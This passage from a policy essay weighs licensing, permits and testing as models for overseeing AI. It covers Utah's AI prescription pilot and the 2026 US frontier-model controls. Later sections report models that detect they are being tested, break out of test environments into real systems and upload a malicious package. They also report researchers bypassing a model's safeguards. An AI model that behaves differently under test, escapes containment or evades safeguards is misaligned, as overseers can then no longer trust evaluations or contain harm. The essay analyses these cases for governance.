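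Supporters can fairly answer that corrections spread as quickly as faults. When one doctor learns from a mistake, thousands of others may go on making it for years, while a developer can repair every copy of its model at once. Doctronic must also log each decision its software makes, which gives investigators a much better record than most doctors' memories. Software may well be safer than a profession once somebody has noticed a fault, but the logs help less with faults that nobody is looking for.

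Frequent updates create another problem. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors had found it too cautious. That may be an improvement, but the 91 percent agreement rate would then describe an older version. An update can alter an AI's behaviour overnight, while a doctor's habits change gradually, so the yearly tests that Bressman and colleagues propose seem too slow. A better rule would return any substantially updated system to full human review until it had matched the previous version's record.

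### Who pays when software is suspended?

Suspending a doctor protects that doctor's patients and warns other doctors that they could lose their livelihood. Software has no livelihood to lose, so suspending it can protect the people it serves but cannot warn other systems in the same way.

In some ways suspension protects patients better when the practitioner is software. Tennessee's licensing boards often spared dangerous colleagues out of sympathy, and boards are less likely to feel sympathy for a model. In Utah's newer pilots, a company must report a severe injury or system failure within 24 hours, and all of its prescriptions then go back to human review. No medical board acts that fast against a doctor. But if a rural clinic came to depend on an AI because it had no doctors left, suspending the AI could leave patients without care, so regulators might tolerate faults they would have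 punished in a small pilot.

The warning has to reach a person or a company, and some writers think this is the main obstacle to letting AI practise. The essay *The Guessing Machine* argues that AMIE, Google's experimental diagnostic system, is barred from practising because nobody knows whom to blame when it is wrong, not because it lacks skill.

Bressman and colleagues propose that liability should depend on how independently an AI works. The supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable when the AI has a restricted licence or does high-risk work, and its developer would be liable when it does lower-risk work more independently. Medical Dialogues' *From Software to Practitioner* adds that such clear rules would help insurers offer cover.

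Holding developers liable makes sense because they can fix the model and have money to lose. The case for holding clinicians liable when they supervise an AI in high-risk work is weaker. They often can't tell why the AI made a recommendation and can't change it, yet they would pay for its mistakes. Developers would also have the least to lose in the work that could harm patients most. Sharing liability between the two would give both a reason to be careful.

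Utah's arrangement shows how easily responsibility can become unclear. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that a licensed doctor stands behind every prescription and that the standards for licensed professionals are "untouched". But under the signed agreement with Doctronic, the state's licensing division won't enforce its rules on unlawful or unprofessional conduct against a doctor whose only role in a renewal is to be the named prescriber. A doctor who never saw the patient could therefore put their name to a harmful renewal without risking their licence.

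Patients can still sue under the agreement, and the office requires companies in its pilots to carry malpractice insurance or set aside their own funds. The state can also end the agreement at any time. Doctronic could therefore lose a lot through liability or the loss of its permission to operate, but it does not face professional discipline.

An opinion article summarised in CLEAR's *Licensing questions when AI provides "professional advice"* proposes, as a general approach, leaving the algorithm unlicensed and putting duties on the organisations that develop and use it, such as testing its accuracy, disclosing its limits, keeping records and paying for foreseeable harm. This would make it clearer who bears the penalty than licensing the software does. The staged scheme is better for deciding which tasks an AI is ready to perform.

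The licence proposed by Bressman and colleagues is closer to a permit, since it allows a particular product to do particular things. It can include supervised practice, a limited scope and regular renewal, all borrowed from the medical profession, because none of these depends on the software fearing for its career. Utah is considering something similar. Its *Healthcare AI* presentation lists "physician licensure" as one of four possible long-term models, with testing by the FDA, a "digital residency" monitored by the state, and enforcement by the licensing division.

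### Rules against unlicensed practice

Most places can restrict AI doctors and lawyers under existing laws, which forbid anyone without a licence to practise medicine or law. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an analysis by the law firm Dinsmore, describes unlicensed practice as the main legal concern about the Doctronic pilot, because the software makes clinical judgements that the law reserves for licensed people. Utah avoided the problem by promising not to enforce the rule.

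A state can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether Nolla's software is also a medical device that needed the FDA's permission. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in the renewal programme, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would let AI prescribe nationwide without human approval.

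These rules restrict some uses of AI much more than others. Doctronic's chatbot had already held more than 14 million conversations about people's health when the company applied to Utah for a waiver, and the waiver doesn't cover those conversations. The company needed it before the chatbot could renew even one prescription. The rule works well for prescriptions because a pharmacist won't hand over the drug without a valid order, but nobody is in a position to refuse when a chatbot only talks to a patient.

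The same is roughly true in law. A program may explain how wills work in general, but advising someone on their own will can count as practising law. In 1999 a federal court in Texas ruled that *Quicken Family Lawyer*, a program that filled in legal forms from the user's answers, was practising law without a licence, and banned its sale in the state. Within months the legislature exempted software clearly labelled as no substitute for a lawyer, and an appeals court lifted the ban. A language model can do much more than that program because it can respond to whatever facts a user describes. CLEAR's summary notes that the line between information and professional advice becomes harder to maintain as AI systems assess people's individual circumstances.

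A ban on unlicensed practice is a crude safety measure because it applies equally to reliable and unreliable AI systems. If no AI can get a licence, a developer can't satisfy the ban by making a better product. A staged licence or permit would at least give good systems a way to qualify.

The ban also lets professions keep out competitors. North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, ordered shops to stop whitening teeth, a service that dentists also sold. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that such a board isn't immune from competition law unless the state actively supervises it. Utah's medical board has less power, because state officials make the final decision on AI pilots. This prevents the board from blocking a competitor to its members, but also from stopping a dangerous pilot.

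Every member who signed the Utah board's letter is a doctor or a physician assistant, and the software could take over some of their work. That is a reason to examine their objections carefully, but it doesn't make them wrong. The Next Web (2026) argues that the concern about safeguards can be separated from "guild interest", and points out that the state's AI office has the task of encouraging AI adoption. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that the five AI specialists overseeing the renewal programme included no doctors. Working alone, neither the board nor the AI office was well placed to judge the software.

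The dispute has improved the process. The board and the AI office now have a joint working group that reviews new proposals before the state approves them, and outside evaluators will examine future applications. It would also help if professional bodies said what evidence would change their minds. The board named none in its letter asking for a suspension. The American College of Physicians opposed automatic renewals only until independent evidence shows that they are safe, effective and fair, which gives Doctronic a standard it could try to meet.

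## Should a powerful model need a government permit before release?

Utah gave Doctronic permission to do one task with one product. A release permit for a frontier model would have to cover a system that people use for almost anything, and a refusal would keep it from everyone. People who favour such permits usually point to new drugs, aircraft and nuclear reactors, which nobody in the United States may sell or operate until a federal agency approves them.

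### How permits work for drugs, aircraft and reactors

In 1937 an American company sold a medicine dissolved in a poisonous liquid without testing it for safety, and more than 100 people died. In 1938 Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but an application took effect automatically if the FDA did not object in time. Congress reversed that default in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly abroad. The FDA must now approve a new drug before it can be sold, and the company must show that it is effective as well as safe.

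A new drug goes through four main steps:

1. The company sends the FDA its laboratory and animal results, then waits 30 days before testing the drug on people. The FDA can stop the study.
2. The company runs trials, usually starting with a few dozen people and ending with hundreds or thousands. It normally discusses the design of the largest trials with the FDA beforehand, including what they will measure, so that it can't choose a flattering measure after seeing the results.
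3. The FDA reviews the evidence, with a target of about ten months for a standard application. If it refuses, it lists the faults in a letter. The company can fix them and reapply, or ask for a hearing and eventually go to court.
4. After approval, the company must report serious side effects. The FDA can add warnings or withdraw the drug.

The last step matters because even large trials miss some dangers. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker withdrew it five years later when a further trial linked it to heart attacks.

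An aircraft maker and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agree at the start which rules apply to a new design and how the maker will show that the design meets them. For a large airliner, any failure that would cause a crash must be expected to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can test this directly, since one aircraft would have to fly for about 114,000 years. The maker instead calculates the figure from the measured failure rates of parts, and must also show that no single failure would bring the aircraft down. Once the aircraft is in service, the FAA can order repairs or ground the whole fleet.

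An applicant for a reactor license must show the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that the plant would withstand specified accidents, such as a broken cooling pipe. The commission also keeps its own inspectors at each operating plant.

All three systems need the product to have a defined use. The FDA approves a drug for a stated disease at a stated dose, and the FAA approves an aircraft to fly within stated limits. They also need something to measure, such as how many patients died or how often a valve stuck. Each agency also needs staff who can tell when the applicant's evidence is wrong.

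The Boeing 737 MAX shows that a regulator can have the legal power to refuse a design but not know enough to use it. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work, and its officials did not fully understand a new flight-control system that could push the aircraft's nose down. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

### From a Senate hearing to an executive order

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, brought the idea to wide attention in May 2023, when he told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI systems above a certain level of capability and take the licence away from companies that broke safety standards. In a paper on frontier regulation published that July, Markus Anderljung and many co-authors wrote that such a system would need safety standards, a duty to register and report to the government, and some means of enforcement. They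 considered licensing as a way to enforce the standards.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had already argued against licences in June. They expected the cost of building a given model to keep falling, so a licensing system would soon have to police far more than a handful of large companies. They also thought licensing would concentrate the industry, leaving society dependent on a few models with the same weaknesses. They thought it would be better to strengthen the places that criminals would attack.

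By 2024 the debate had turned to the comparison with drug approval. Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell wrote a paper titled "An FDA for AI?" *Certified Safe* (2024) argued that requiring approval before release deserved serious consideration, but listed several preparations the government should make first. This order fits the 737 MAX case well. An agency that has the power to refuse models but can't yet evaluate them will either approve whatever it receives or refuse for poor reasons.

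### The order of June 2026

The Trump administration came to office opposed to AI regulation. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking, and on 2 June the president signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order required agencies to write a classified test of how well models can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".

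The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reads this as a rejection of "an FDA for AI". But it points out that the same section creates what a compulsory system would most need, a government test of when a model has become dangerous.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified gaps in the voluntary arrangement. Major developers could decline to take part, the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, or the review could be too short to find the risks. The order also provided no new money.

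### Anthropic's two withdrawn models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group working on computer defence. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model, wherever they were. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

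Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company later learned that the government had seen a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models the company tested, including older Anthropic models and a Chinese model, could write the same demonstration.

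If that is right, the withdrawal removed very little danger. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, and the government has not published its own evidence. According to S&P Global, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, said the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs an export licence for something. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the department often sends these letters to firms that sell chip-making equipment to China, but had never sent one nearly this broad.

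The directive's legal basis was doubtful. Under American export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. But Fable's users send questions and get answers without ever seeing the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory might ask millions of questions and train a copy on the answers. The article doubts that this possibility is enough, because the rules also exempt finished software that a competitor could reverse-engineer with effort. A company sued over the directive on 23 June.

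Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a post in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model.

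### GPT-5.6 and the hidden framework

OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-5.6 model to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it gave access only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), the company objected to making such vetting permanent but considered complying the best way to get to a wider release. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved the wider release.

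The White House finished its voluntary framework for testing models at the start of August, but it did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or when testing would begin (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration then declined to hand over key documents, The Information reported in early November in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

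In October, Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress called the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an article for the legal website Lawfare. Outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who had seen it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had already described the June order as an involuntary approval system in practice.

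They are right about GPT-5.6. OpenAI had finished the model but waited for the government's consent before releasing it widely. No law made OpenAI wait, but it had just watched Anthropic lose its two best models for 18 days. It is hard to tell whether officials have held back other models since then, because the framework is secret.

The latest developments rely more on promises. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord of voluntary commitments on AI safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). In early December, the companies were reported to be hiring outside safety auditors by the end of the month, with dates in January for standards on controlling their models and for reviews by their boards (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). An auditor can report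 a problem, but an official could stop the release only under a permit system.

### How this differs from a drug permit

| | New drug | Frontier model in the US, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Published laws, rules and guidance | A classified test and an unpublished framework |
| Who must prove what | The company must show that the drug is safe and works | Unclear; Anthropic had to satisfy officials after they had acted |
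| Deadline | A target of about ten months | Up to 30 days of voluntary access, but no deadline for a decision |
| Reasons | A letter listing the faults | No specific details in Anthropic's letter |
| Appeal | A hearing, then the courts | None in the order, which creates no enforceable rights |
| Afterwards | Compulsory reports of serious side effects | Voluntary promises to share information |

The 2026 system was much faster than a ten-month drug-style review, which would outlast many models because developers replace them every few months. GPT-5.6 waited 12 days for approval. The system was fast partly because it left out safeguards. The departments of State, Defense and Energy review ordinary export licence applications, but Kessler said that an "is informed" letter doesn't need their formal sign-off.

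Some secrecy is reasonable, because developers who knew the exact questions in a hacking test could train their models to do well or badly on it. But an examiner can publish what the test covers and the score needed to pass while keeping the questions secret, and a company that fails can see its own results in private. National security doesn't explain why the public can't know who makes the decision or how long it may take.

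Anthropic had just lost 18 days of sales, but it accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as in the drug model, provided that a law sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* also calls on Congress to allow temporary restrictions on models, with compulsory disclosure and court review. Congress would have to act before a president could openly require permits. The June order cited no statute that would support such a requirement, and an analysis in Just Security concludes that without one, the courts would quickly block it.

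### Stopping harm before it happens

Thalidomide is the best example in favor of permits. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept asking the drug's American distributor for better evidence, and while she waited, doctors in Europe discovered that it caused birth defects. Only a few babies were affected in the United States, where the company had handed out samples. A lawsuit could have compensated families only after their children had been injured.

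A permit adds more protection when a company can't take its product back. Fable ran on computers that Anthropic controlled or rented, so the company could withdraw it in an evening. For a model like that, a government power to order quick withdrawal gives much of the protection of a permit, though it can't prevent harm in the first few days. If a company publishes a model's weights, people can copy them and run them anywhere, and no order can bring them back. The case for requiring a permit is therefore much stronger for published weights than for a model that customers can reach only through the developer.

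Permits for publishing weights also raise the hardest legal questions. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any system for licensing weights should include free-speech protections, even though nobody yet knows whether weights count as speech. American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require government permission to publish. A national permit also would not stop a foreign company from publishing weights abroad, a narrower version of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection.

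### Delay and mistaken refusals

Kelsey's caution turned out well, but agencies can also be too cautious. If the FDA approves a harmful drug, the victims are easy to find and Congress holds hearings. If it delays a good one, the patients who die without it usually never learn that it could have saved them. Officials therefore have a reason to ask for another study before approving a drug.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model would bring its users $500 million of benefits a week and that a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. A four-week review would cost $2 billion in lost benefits, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.2 percentage points. A ten-month review would cost about $22 billion and would have to lower the chance by about 2.2 points. A short review is therefore fairly easy to justify for a model that might be very dangerous, but one as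 long as a drug review is hard to justify for most models.

A permit requirement assumes that the review can identify dangerous models. Suppose that ten of a thousand models are dangerous, and that the test catches 80 percent of those but wrongly flags 10 percent of the safe ones. The agency would refuse eight dangerous models and 99 safe ones, and approve two dangerous ones. Refusing all 107 might still be right if the possible harm were large enough. But more than nine in ten refusals would be mistakes, so the agency would need to give developers its reasons and some way to challenge them.

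In June 2026 nobody had agreed what result should count as a failure. Every developer's safeguards have some weakness, and Anthropic argued that recalling a model over one narrow bypass would stop nearly all new releases if the rule applied to every developer. The FDA, similarly, approves drugs that have side effects. Anthropic and several other companies are drafting a way to score a bypass by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily an attacker could use it, and how hard it is to discover. The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion if other models could do the same thing. Such a scale could give a permit agency something definite to measure, but the government should not let the companies set the pass mark.

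### Who would gain power?

Applying for a permit costs money, and large companies can spread the cost over more sales. The FDA charges over $4 million to review a new drug application with clinical data, and the trials cost far more. A company that already has approval may come to favor a strict system because it keeps competitors out, which is one reason people were wary when Altman asked for one. A high threshold would help by exempting smaller developers. The FRONTIER Act's heaviest duties, for instance, apply only to developers that have spent at least $10 billion on AI, for whom a fee would be trivial. But this wouldn't prevent the kind of capture seen at the FAA, which depended on the manufacturer's own experts.

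The events of 2026 made people worry more about the government's power than about the companies'. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that an administration able to block a developer's revenue can demand concessions, which might first concern safety but eventually extend to what a model may say. The Center for American Progress gives the example of a president who secretly lets one party's national committee use a new model before an election and keeps it from the other. The Center considers the risk greater because the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic when it restricted the company's models.

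Neither organisation has shown that officials abused the power in June, but their argument doesn't depend on it, because outsiders can't tell an honest decision from a vindictive one under a secret system. The FDA also has enormous power over companies, but it has to give reasons that a judge can read. The danger of political control is therefore a good argument against the 2026 arrangement and a weaker one against permits created by statute. It is still a serious argument where a model answers questions about politics, because a president is more likely to take offence at those answers than at a drug.

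### Uses that nobody can list

A drug company seeking approval names the disease it wants to treat. Doctors can and often do prescribe the drug for other conditions, but the dose and the human body stay much the same. A frontier AI developer can't give a useful list of what people will do with its model, and customers can connect the model to new tools after release, so a permit would apply to something that keeps changing.

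A permit could instead set limits on a few dangerous abilities. The agency would ask whether the model can find and exploit serious weaknesses in software without help, or guide a novice through making a biological weapon. If it can, the developer would have to show that its safeguards hold and that thieves can't easily steal the weights. Nobody would need to list the harmless uses. The June order takes this approach, but its test covers only hacking, so a model dangerous in another way might never be covered.

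The approach works for dangers that experts have already thought of. It can't provide the kind of assurance the FAA requires for an airliner, because a model has no separate parts with known failure rates from which to calculate the chance of disaster. Releasing a new version or adding a powerful new tool would also require at least a partial retest, as a major change to an aircraft does. And a model that recognises the test could still fool officials. A release permit should therefore certify only that a model passed specified tests on a certain date, not that it is safe.

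### Danger before release

A permit required at release comes too late to address some of the risks. OpenAI was testing its models internally when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Thieves can also steal a model's weights before release, and developers use their newest models to help build the next ones. A company denied a release permit could keep taking these risks, perhaps for longer than if it had been allowed to sell the model.

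The older systems deal with this by requiring permission earlier. A drug company needs the FDA's consent before it first tests a drug on people, and a utility needs permission to build a reactor as well as to run it. The equivalent for AI would be a permit to train a very large model or to use it widely inside the company. That would be much more intrusive than a release permit, and officials would have to decide before anyone could measure what the model can do.

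Reporting requirements are a more modest first step. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation to make developers tell the government how they use AI to develop new models. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) has called for mandatory incident reports and more visibility into how companies use models internally. With that information, an agency could learn which models needed its attention before their developers set a release date, and could build the expertise it would need to refuse a release.

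## What do all these comparisons leave out?

Each comparison so far has its own weak points, such as the lack of a pass mark for an AI auditor. A broader objection is that the older cases are all too limited to guide AI oversight, because they come from a world of slower and more predictable dangers. *Analysis of key AI analogies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that no precedent closely matches AI across the 50 or more dimensions that matter for governance.

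By Hesse's test, a difference matters only if the older institution depended on something missing in the case of AI. Five differences might pass that test for every comparison: some AI failures could leave nobody to learn from them, test results may not carry over to real use, a model may detect that it is being tested, the technology changes very fast, and one system serves many purposes.

### Learning from accidents

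Fire codes and drug laws were written after people had died in fires and poisonings. In The Roots of Progress' *A plea for solutionism on AI safety*, Jason Crawford calls this "a reliable path to safety", but notes the drawback that people had to die first. Early X-ray technicians, for instance, worked without shielding, and many lost hands to radiation damage before anyone changed the practice.

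*Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) argues that regulators may not get the chance to learn from disasters with advanced AI. Many of the proposals Korzekwa had seen followed what he calls the product safety model, in which a developer builds and tests a system, then either releases it or sends it back for more work. This assumes that most harm comes after release. But a capable AI system might copy itself to other computers, get into critical infrastructure or manipulate people while its developers are still testing it. Korzekwa thinks such systems may become very dangerous before anyone understands them well, and may, with little warning, learn to hide what they are doing. A disaster could then be too severe for society to survive and write better rules.

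Korzekwa was right that the danger begins before release. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, when they had no customers.

One reply, drawn from Crawford's history, is that governments increasingly required safety work in advance over the twentieth century. Drugs now go through trials, and buildings must meet a code before they open. Developers of self-driving cars have done far more testing than the first carmakers did. Nuclear regulation never relied on frequent accidents either. The objection therefore defeats a simple comparison with fire codes, but it is much weaker against comparisons with drugs or reactors.

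It also matters whether small failures come before large ones. The break-ins of 2026 did little lasting damage, and they taught developers that their test environments leaked. People can learn from minor incidents as long as major ones would have the same causes. This would stop working if a system became so good at concealment that people no longer saw its small failures while the danger grew. Nobody has shown that this will happen, but if people saw no incidents, they couldn't tell whether there were none or the system was hiding them.

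Korzekwa accepts that a good policy will probably include rules like those for product safety, especially in the early years, but he objects to relying on them alone.

### Why a crash test works

An engineer who crashes a car at 50 kilometres an hour also learns something about crashes at 30. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, attribute this to a causal theory, which in its simplest form is Newton's second law:

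force = mass × acceleration

A slower car decelerates less sharply in the same kind of crash, so the force on it is smaller. Drug trials use theory in a similar way. If the right dose depends on body weight, researchers can test the drug on patients of various weights and predict its effect on other people of those weights.

Deep learning, the method behind today's language models, has no such theory. In training, a model picks up whatever patterns in the data help it give the expected answer, and nobody can list those patterns afterwards. Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a regulator testing a talking toy for children with a short list of requests, some harmless and some about building bombs. By chance, the word "help" appears in all the dangerous requests and none of the safe ones. A toy that refused any request containing "help" would get a perfect score but could still explain bomb-making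 to a child who asked it to "provide instructions".

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, describes a similar case in medicine. A tool for predicting sepsis did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. That information was in the test data, but it couldn't help warn a doctor who had not yet noticed the illness.

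The contrast with older products is real, but Stanovsky and colleagues overstate it. Newton's law is little help in predicting how a car will do in a crash from a different angle. When the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety began testing impacts on a car's front corner in 2012, several models that had done well in its older tests did badly. And a drug trial can partly make up for an incomplete understanding of the drug, because the people who later take it resemble the people in the trial.

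### Three million trials

Statisticians have a simple rule for how much a clean record proves. If a system fails with probability *p* each time, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives the rule of three:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After *n* trials without a failure, a tester can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The 1.2 percent figure for Utah's 250 prescription renewals came from this rule. To show that a system fails less than once in a million times, a tester needs about three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million.

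AI is easier to test on this scale than most older products. Nobody could crash-test three million cars, but a developer could put three million questions to a chatbot for $30,000 if each cost a cent. If each test took an hour, 10,000 copies of the model working at once would finish all three million in under two weeks. Checking the results reliably would be harder than running the tests.

The rule also requires the trials to be independent and representative. A thousand rewordings of one question are not a thousand independent trials, since a single quirk could produce the same result in all of them. The questions must also resemble those that users will ask next year, perhaps with tools that don't exist yet. The rule is almost no help with deliberate misuse, because a criminal keeps searching for a request that works instead of choosing requests at random. Three million ordinary requests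 that cause no harm are therefore weak evidence that a criminal's search will fail.

Stanovsky and colleagues conclude that, without a major advance, a person should have to approve what AI does in high-risk uses. For low-risk uses, they say developers should define the ways their system can fail and warn users that nobody can fully prevent these failures. This advice is sensible for a medical chatbot if the reviewer doesn't simply trust the computer. It is harder to apply to an agent that takes thousands of actions in an hour, and it doesn't address dangers that arise during development.

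### Products that notice the test

Electrical wiring behaves the same whether or not an inspector is present, but software can behave differently when it is tested, even without anything like human understanding. Korzekwa recounts an experiment in which the researcher Charles Ofria was simulating evolution and wanted to remove mutations that made his digital organisms reproduce faster. He measured each new mutant in a separate test environment and deleted the fast ones. Reproduction rates held steady for a while and then began to rise again. The organisms had evolved to recognise the test environment and stop reproducing there.

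Language models can even write down that they suspect a test. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in nearly every case that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend. Help Net Security reported in November that the model broke out of a deliberately weakened test environment far less often than Mythos 5 had. But it also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected a test, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The scores alone can't show whether the model has really improved or just behaves better when it suspects a test.

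The opposite mistake, taking a real system for a simulation, can be just as dangerous. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models broke into real outside systems during tests of their hacking ability. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide their actions. It concluded that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

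This objection applies to all the older tools, because certifiers, insurers, examiners and permit agencies all rely on tests. But it isn't entirely new. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and pollute less during it. Outside researchers had noticed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road, and European regulators have since added road tests. People also behave differently when tested. Factory owners tidy up before inspections and doctors are careful in front of examiners, which is why inspectors arrive unannounced and licensing boards take complaints from patients.

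The remedy in each case was to gather evidence from ordinary use. AI developers can do the same by monitoring their models in use and by building tests from real conversations, since such tests are harder for a model to distinguish from ordinary use. They can also study a model's internal activity for signs that it has detected a test. Volkswagen's cheating was easier to deal with in one respect, because engineers had programmed it deliberately and prosecutors could charge them, whereas training can lead a model to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it.

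### A three-year code and a four-month technology

The US national electrical code appears in a new edition every three years. METR measures AI progress by the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model can complete half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), published in November, it found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. One edition of the code would therefore span ten doublings:

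36 months ÷ 3.6 months = 10, and 2¹⁰ = 1,024

If the trend held, models would handle tasks about a thousand times as long by the next edition. The best public models can now manage some tasks of up to 27 hours, so a thousandfold increase would mean tasks of more than 13 years of full-time work. A committee that wrote detailed rules for today's models would be regulating very different models before it met to revise those rules.

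The trend may not hold for three years, and it is based mainly on software tasks. The ability to complete longer tasks also doesn't translate directly into greater danger or usefulness. *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk by Narayanan published in the AI as Normal Technology newsletter, distinguishes what an AI agent can do from how reliably it does it. His team measured whether agents gave consistent results, handled small changes, detected their own failures, and failed in ways that people could repair. Over roughly two years, reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points, while capability rose dramatically.

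Some rules also age more slowly than others. A fuse cuts off a dangerous current whatever the householder has plugged in. Similarly, a rule that limits an AI agent to the files and accounts its task requires applies whichever model runs the agent, and so does a duty to report a break-in within 72 hours. A rule that names a particular test or a fixed amount of computing power will go out of date much sooner.

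Even a general rule needs review when abilities jump, because a barrier that contained last year's model may not contain this year's. A law could tie reviews to the technology instead of the calendar, for example by requiring a new review of containment whenever tested ability has doubled. On METR's trend, that would mean three or four reviews a year. This is demanding, but developers already replace their models every few months and have to test the new ones anyway.

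### Countless purposes

An article in Fortune (2026) argues that tests before release can't work for AI, because regulators would have to foresee every harmful task, tool and setting. Although the article criticizes older frameworks, the "AI Safety Management System" it proposes instead is a kind of system that an older industry already uses. In aviation, where such systems are common, a company continually looks for hazards, reports them and checks whether its remedies work.

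Another reply draws on the history of electricity, which also has countless uses. Underwriters Laboratories tested lamps and other products rather than electricity itself, while inspectors checked the wiring in buildings. Similarly, a health regulator could deal with medical chatbots and a bank regulator with automated lending, without anyone having to judge the underlying model for every purpose.

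Narayanan and Kapoor favour this approach for misuse as well. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for an advertisement or a fraud. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training can stop the fraud without restricting the advertisement. Narayanan and Kapoor compare trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

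The reply is weaker for general agents. A lamp has one job, but an agent with access to somebody's email, bank account and work files does whatever job its user gives it. Leicht argues in *AI Is Not A Product* that product-style rules ignore AI's generality and autonomy, and favors regulating what goes into building AI instead. Professional licensing copes better than product certification with unforeseen cases, which doctors meet every day, but it relies on the doctor's judgement to handle them.

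Many uses of AI will also lack the clear chain of blame that the older systems relied on. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast cars with social media. When a car's brakes fail, investigators can usually trace the fault and the maker's reputation suffers at once, but researchers still disagree about how much harm social media feeds have caused. They expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others social media. Fire codes, insurance and licences offer much more guidance on the uses that resemble cars.

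### The case for treating AI as normal

Narayanan and Kapoor would reject much of the charge, because they think AI is less exceptional than the charge implies. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, both of which transformed society over decades. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electric power. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and gained little. The large gains came only after they rearranged the whole factory around the assembly line and changed how they trained and hired workers.

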